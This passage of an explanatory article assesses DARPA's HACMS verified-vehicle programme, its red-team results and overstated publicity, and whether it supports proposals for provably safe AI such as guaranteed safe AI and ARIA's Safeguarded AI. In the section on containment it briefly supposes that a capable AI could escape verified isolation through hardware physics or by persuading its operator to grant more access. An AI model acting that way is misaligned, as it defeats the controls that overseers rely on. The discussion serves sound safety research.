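The crash that Draper reports shows how such a proof can fail. The red team caused it by exploiting a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. A vehicle travelling at speed v with constant deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If it is moving at 6 metres per second and the model assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the calculated stopping distance is 3 metres. If the brakes produce only half that deceleration, the vehicle needs 6 metres, and it will hit an obstacle that the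 software treated as far enough away. Draper doesn't say whether the vehicle used Carnegie Mellon's monitor, but any monitor of this kind depends on the assumed deceleration.

Carnegie Mellon University says it deployed its technology on vehicles including the self-driving truck, which appeared in the final demonstration in April 2017. Draper's published summary includes no separate security result for the truck.

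### "Hack-proof" drones

In a February 2015 segment on HACMS, the CBS program *60 Minutes* showed engineers from Galois, one of the contractors, hacking a quadcopter. As Trustworthy Systems points out, the segment left out the demonstration of the new software defeating the same attack. The broadcast therefore gave viewers good evidence that ordinary drones were insecure, but no evidence that HACMS had solved the problem.

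Later publicity tended to overstate what the program had achieved. In 2017 Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins told reporters that his team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". *Secure mathematically-assured composition of control models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2017), the air team's formal report to the government, makes a narrower claim in its abstract, that the software is provably secure against "many classes of cyber-attack". This claim matches the theorems, which cover specific properties of specific components.

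In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON security convention in Las Vegas to attack the quadcopter, the first time it had opened the challenge to everyone. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* called the software "hack-proof" and "unhackable". The hackers could do whatever they wanted with the camera software, but Raymond Richards, the DARPA program manager, said none of them took over the drone. DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety rules.

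The challenge adds only a little evidence to the earlier tests. Air Force Magazine doesn't report how many people took part, how long they spent or how much they knew about the code. The professional red team had also already failed at much the same task, despite having six weeks and full documentation.

### From demonstrations to use

Fisher and colleagues hoped military agencies would begin to require proofs of correctness when they bought equipment. Companies would then have to develop the necessary skills, which they could also use for civilian products like insulin pumps, but most of what followed was more modest.

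During Phase 3, researchers carried out transition studies with existing military programs, covering small ground robots, self-driving kits for transport vehicles, control systems on ships, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which HACMS technologies could help, and some included a working prototype for part of the system. A related civilian project also stopped at the prototype stage. *Security Hardened Cyber Components for Nuclear Power Plants* (Franusich, 2016) describes a proof-of-concept toolkit from SpiralGen, one of Carnegie Mellon's subcontractors.

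In April 2017 DARPA gave the Rockwell Collins team a new contract to secure military platforms, and the early work was to support the US Navy. *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks* (Daigle, 2017) reports that the team had just demonstrated its technology in an unmanned helicopter, a small drone and a soldier's vision helmet. Neither Daigle nor McKenna names the Navy systems involved, so the contract is evidence that the military was interested in the technology, but not that it had put the software into service.

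In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress required the Department of Defense to study programming methods developed under "various programs such as the HACMS program", but did not require it to use them. Fisher credits the project's success for this clause.

DARPA continued the technical work in the CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) program, with several of the same researchers. HACMS had shown that engineers could build a secure vehicle from a verified design, and CASE gave them more help producing that design. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes CASE tools that could automatically change a system's architecture to counter a threat and generate trustworthy components from specifications. The tools could also place old code inside virtual machines, as the air team had done on the helicopter. The University of Kansas, listed by Collins Aerospace as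 a partner, worked on verified attestation, a way for one computer to check that another is running the software it should be.

Engineers also continued to put seL4 on ground vehicles. *The seL4 Microkernel* (VanVossen, Millwood and colleagues, 2019) proposes seL4 as a foundation for vehicle electronics and describes what it took to make such a system work. The slides *securing ros* describe a later retrofit in which engineers placed a firewall around a vehicle's radio and monitored its network traffic. They demonstrated the retrofit on the vehicle, and a red team failed to defeat it. The engineers also had trouble with USB devices and with starting the virtual machines in the right order.

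In December 2023 DARPA named HACMS its "10 Year Game Changer", an award for the program judged a decade later to have had the most impact. The award reflects DARPA's opinion of its own program and doesn't show how widely people use the results. Richards had argued in 2021 that formal methods had reached a "tipping point", and Air Force Magazine supported this by citing verified components in Google's and Firefox's web browsers and in Amazon's cloud services. Enormous numbers of people use these components, but they are evidence for formal methods in general, and the magazine doesn't trace them to HACMS.

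None of these accounts describes a military vehicle running HACMS software in routine service. DARPA has since started another program, PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), to develop proof tools that software engineers can use without specialist training. In 2025, eight years after HACMS ended, the agency was still pressing the armed services to adopt formal methods, which suggests they were not yet normal practice there.

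## Why HACMS is cited for provably safe AI and how far the comparison holds

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before using them. HACMS is an attractive precedent because engineers put verified software on real vehicles and professional hackers then attacked it. Yet the two papers that set out the approach never mention the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) does cite seL4, the verified microkernel that HACMS used, but *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) does not.

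David Dalrymple, known as davidad, explicitly likens Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, to HACMS. He was the programme's first director and a lead author of the 2024 paper. His comparison appears in *British DARPA to build AI gatekeepers for quantitative safety guarantees*, a news article that says HACMS produced an "unhackable" quadcopter and proved that formal verification can create bug-free software. Both descriptions go too far, since the red team found critical communications flaws in the final vehicles and much of their software had no proof of correctness. The programme's current director, Ammann, is more careful in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, which cites HACMS as showing what was possible "in principle" in cybersecurity.

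### The two proposals

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro begin with the fact that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is quick, and a checker for the MetaMath proof system takes only 300 lines of Python. People would therefore have to trust the checker and the specification, but they wouldn't have to trust the AI that found the proof or even understand the proof.

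The plan relies on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checks into hardware, so that an AI chip would run only certified programs and a DNA synthesiser would operate only with a proof of safety.

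They expect that the AI systems people finally deploy would generally not be neural networks, which are too messy inside to verify. Neural networks learn well because training can improve them through many small adjustments, but once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. An AI could write that code directly, or researchers could extract it from the network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers.

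Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe AI the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. The argument is weaker than it sounds because a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. Even a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. For the world outside the computer, the lack of a proof may only mean that the axioms describe the world too loosely.

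The 2024 paper has 17 authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, and covers a broader family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts:

- A world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It gives a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right.
- A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) under that world model. The number could be the probability that the policy causes a defined kind of harm.
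- A verifier computes or bounds that number. The system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

The guarantee can be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing time. The world model corresponds to H and E in DARPA's theorem, which describe the hardware and the environment. HACMS could keep E fairly small because most of its proofs were about software, but a world model for an AI that gives medical advice would have to include the human body.

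### What HACMS supports

The case for provably safe AI combines three claims that need different evidence.

HACMS best supports the claim that verified software can contain an untrusted AI. seL4's isolation theorem holds whatever program runs inside a partition, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a virus. The red team started with full control of a partition and failed to break out in six weeks. But a very capable AI might exploit something the theorem doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. An AI could also persuade its operator to grant it more access, which a proof about the kernel can't rule out.

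HACMS offers almost no evidence that AI can make verified software cheap. People wrote its most demanding proofs, with help from automated tools. The cost limited how much they could verify, which shows why cheaper proofs would matter.

The boldest claim is that developers can prove that an AI's effects on the world will be safe. The closest work in HACMS was Carnegie Mellon University's proof that robots would stop before hitting an obstacle. That proof covered one kind of harm and used a short equation of motion, and the red team made a ground vehicle crash by exploiting a poor model of its braking. The work supports the idea that engineers can prove narrow physical properties, but it gives little reason to expect a proof that a general-purpose AI will do no harm.

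### A learned model on the quadcopter

Suppose engineers replace the quadcopter's untrusted camera software with a neural network that looks for safe landing sites. The network runs in the same virtual machine as the old software. It sends images and suggested coordinates to the ground station, and an operator decides where to land.

seL4 would still stop the network from rewriting the flight code or reading the cryptographic keys. Even if the network were malicious, it could affect the rest of the aircraft only through the messages it is allowed to send.

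Suppose the network misclassifies a crowded playground as an empty field. Its message is well formed and travels through a permitted channel, so seL4 delivers it. The operator trusts the suggestion and sends a genuine landing command, which passes the cryptographic check. The quadcopter lands on the playground even though every verified component has met its specification.

A geofence wouldn't prevent this either, because it keeps the aircraft inside the permitted area but doesn't distinguish between places within it. Giving the network authority to issue landing commands itself would make matters worse, because HACMS treated every authorised command as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft.

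To rule out the accident by verifying the network, engineers would need a precise statement of which arrangements of pixels show an empty field, and nobody has one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system instead. Engineers could require that the aircraft never descend within five metres of a person, without defining what a person looks like in an image. But they would still have to show that the aircraft detects people reliably enough.

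A second sensor could help. If a camera and a heat sensor each miss a person at most once in 1,000 landings, and their failures are independent, both will miss the person at most once in a million. But independence is a strong assumption, because smoke might blind the camera on the same hot day that makes people hard to pick out by their heat. The guarantee would therefore depend on measurements and a model of the weather, as well as proofs about code.

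### Missing specifications

Mike Dodds of Galois argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most software has no precise specification to verify it against. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it produces a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Dodds thinks humanity could do it with enough money and mathematicians, because researchers have already verified a compiler. He thinks humanity would fail if the aliens asked for a verified web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

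Dodds hypothesizes that, with a good specification, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". Good specifications tend to be mathematically simple, have a clear boundary and change little as the system develops. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description and are the best-known successes of formal verification, but he considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. This matters for the HACMS precedent because DARPA funded the program partly because a compiler and a microkernel had been verified.

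Tegmark and Omohundro reply that researchers can start with properties that are easy to state, such as nobody being able to access a computer without valid credentials. HACMS suggests that even this property is harder to specify than it seems. A specification that mentioned only valid credentials would have allowed the replay attack the red team found in the quadcopter's early communication software.

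Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They also note that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. Such help would probably have caught the replay problem, which security engineers already understood. It would help less where people disagree about what counts as harm, because a tool can expose the disagreement but can't settle it.

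### Models of the physical world and of people

A proof about physical effects is only as reliable as the model it assumes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that such a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. New physics is probably the least serious problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that current theories are extremely accurate under everyday conditions, but that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

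The 2024 paper gives three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this guaranteed probability is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends on justifying the value of ε, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

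The paper also argues that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could inspect them or that a verifier could use them. The paper's remaining reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and HACMS benefited from writing its assumptions down, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

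People are harder to model than brakes, so the paper proposes describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. If a drone needs three seconds to abort a landing and a pedestrian can run at five metres per second in any direction, the drone must keep at least 15 metres from every pedestrian. This gives a strong guarantee without predicting anyone's behaviour, but on a busy street the drone could never land. The approach is even harder to apply to an AI that talks to people, because the set of things they might do after a conversation is enormous.

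Some critics support formal verification but doubt that it can provide guarantees on this scale. One of them, who had declined to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper, commented on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of possible projects. The critic argued that safety depends on the surrounding social and technical context, and asked how anyone would specify a biology lab that blocks dangerous work but allows valuable biosecurity research.

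The same critic offered to bet up to $10,000 against several of the projects, including a mechanical lock that could be proven impossible to pick, and another participant wanted to take the bet. The lock is a useful test because its specification is short and its physics is familiar, but the proof has to cover a manufactured object and an inventive attacker.

### Neural networks without a compact specification

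Engineers can write a specification for a microkernel, even if it takes years to prove that the code meets it. There is no short description of what a language model's billions of learned numbers should compute. HACMS avoided this kind of problem by rewriting important software in languages designed for verification.

Tegmark and Omohundro would similarly replace the network with code. They concede that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network. This would make the HACMS comparison much closer, because engineers would again be verifying ordinary programs, but it depends on interpretability tools that could translate a whole network faithfully.

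Dalrymple and colleagues would leave the network as it is and verify its outputs. They compare this to chess, where the rules are far simpler than a strategy for playing well. A checker can use the rules to reject an illegal move, however the player chose it. This works when the rules are known. In the landing example, the checker would need a way to determine whether people are on the ground, so the hard problem becomes building the world model instead of verifying the network.

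### How AI is changing the cost of proofs

If a specification exists, AI can help reduce the expense that Dodds describes. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 depended on this, and progress has been fast. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

In 2025 a group that included Tegmark published *A benchmark for vericoding*, which tests whether AI can write programs together with proofs that they meet formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language whose automated solver does much of the proving. Verus checks programs written in Rust, and Lean is a proof assistant that usually needs more detailed proofs. The tasks also differed between languages, so the languages alone don't explain the gaps. On the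 narrower task of getting Dafny to verify existing programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

The benchmark measured success rates, not costs, and it supplied the specifications. The results show that AI can do much of the work that once required an expert, but not that it could verify something like seL4, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

Larger programs are easier to verify when the proof divides into parts. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a search through 2²ⁿ candidate proofs. If the proof splits into two independent halves, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates. For n = 20, that reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million. The HACMS air team's component contracts relied on the same principle.

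AI has also made writing code faster, so there is more software to check. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying that much code by hand would take about 21 person-years. The seL4 proof was unusually laborious, but the comparison shows why Ammann thinks verification has fallen behind code generation.

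If proofs became easier to produce, people would still be responsible for the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these as verification grows, and plans tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. The HACMS red team's findings support this focus, since several of the remaining flaws came from specifications and models that didn't capture what people wanted.

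### Fisher, ARIA and Safeguarded AI

Fisher, who founded HACMS, later returned to DARPA to head its Information Innovation Office. The office's programs include PROVERS, which aims to make proof tools easier to use. In February 2026 she became chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in the UK and runs Safeguarded AI.

The programme was under way before she arrived. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI operate only within agreed safety limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write a safety specification and a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. Other AI models would train the autonomous system and search for a proof that it met the specification. A small verified program would check the proof before anyone deployed the system.

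One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had not acted. This addresses the gap in the landing example because it limits a command's consequences as well as who may send it. He planned to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, and hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

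The revised plan is less ambitious about international agreement. Ammann says it changed because AI advanced faster than the programme had expected and a timely consensus on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple has become a technical advisor, according to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

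The new focus brings Safeguarded AI closer to HACMS, which also used verification to protect important software from attackers. The main difference is that HACMS depended on a few specialists to write the proofs, while Ammann wants large groups of AI agents to produce verified software with a small human team overseeing them.

Safeguarded AI still aims to verify systems that contain neural networks, which HACMS did not attempt. One method uses mathematical objects called certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For a hovering drone, a certificate could be a function that assigns a number to every combination of position and speed, with zero for a steady hover. If the controller always makes the number fall towards zero, the drone will settle into its hover. An AI can search for such a function, and a simple checker can confirm that it works for the given model of the drone.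 The result would be a proof about the drone's physical behaviour, but it might not hold in a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

Dalrymple's comparison and Ammann's citation show that the programme's leaders see HACMS as a precedent, but not that HACMS shaped the programme's design. Fisher's appointment is a personal link between the two programmes. However, the revised plan appeared only three months after she started, and Ammann attributes the change to faster AI progress and poor prospects for international agreement.
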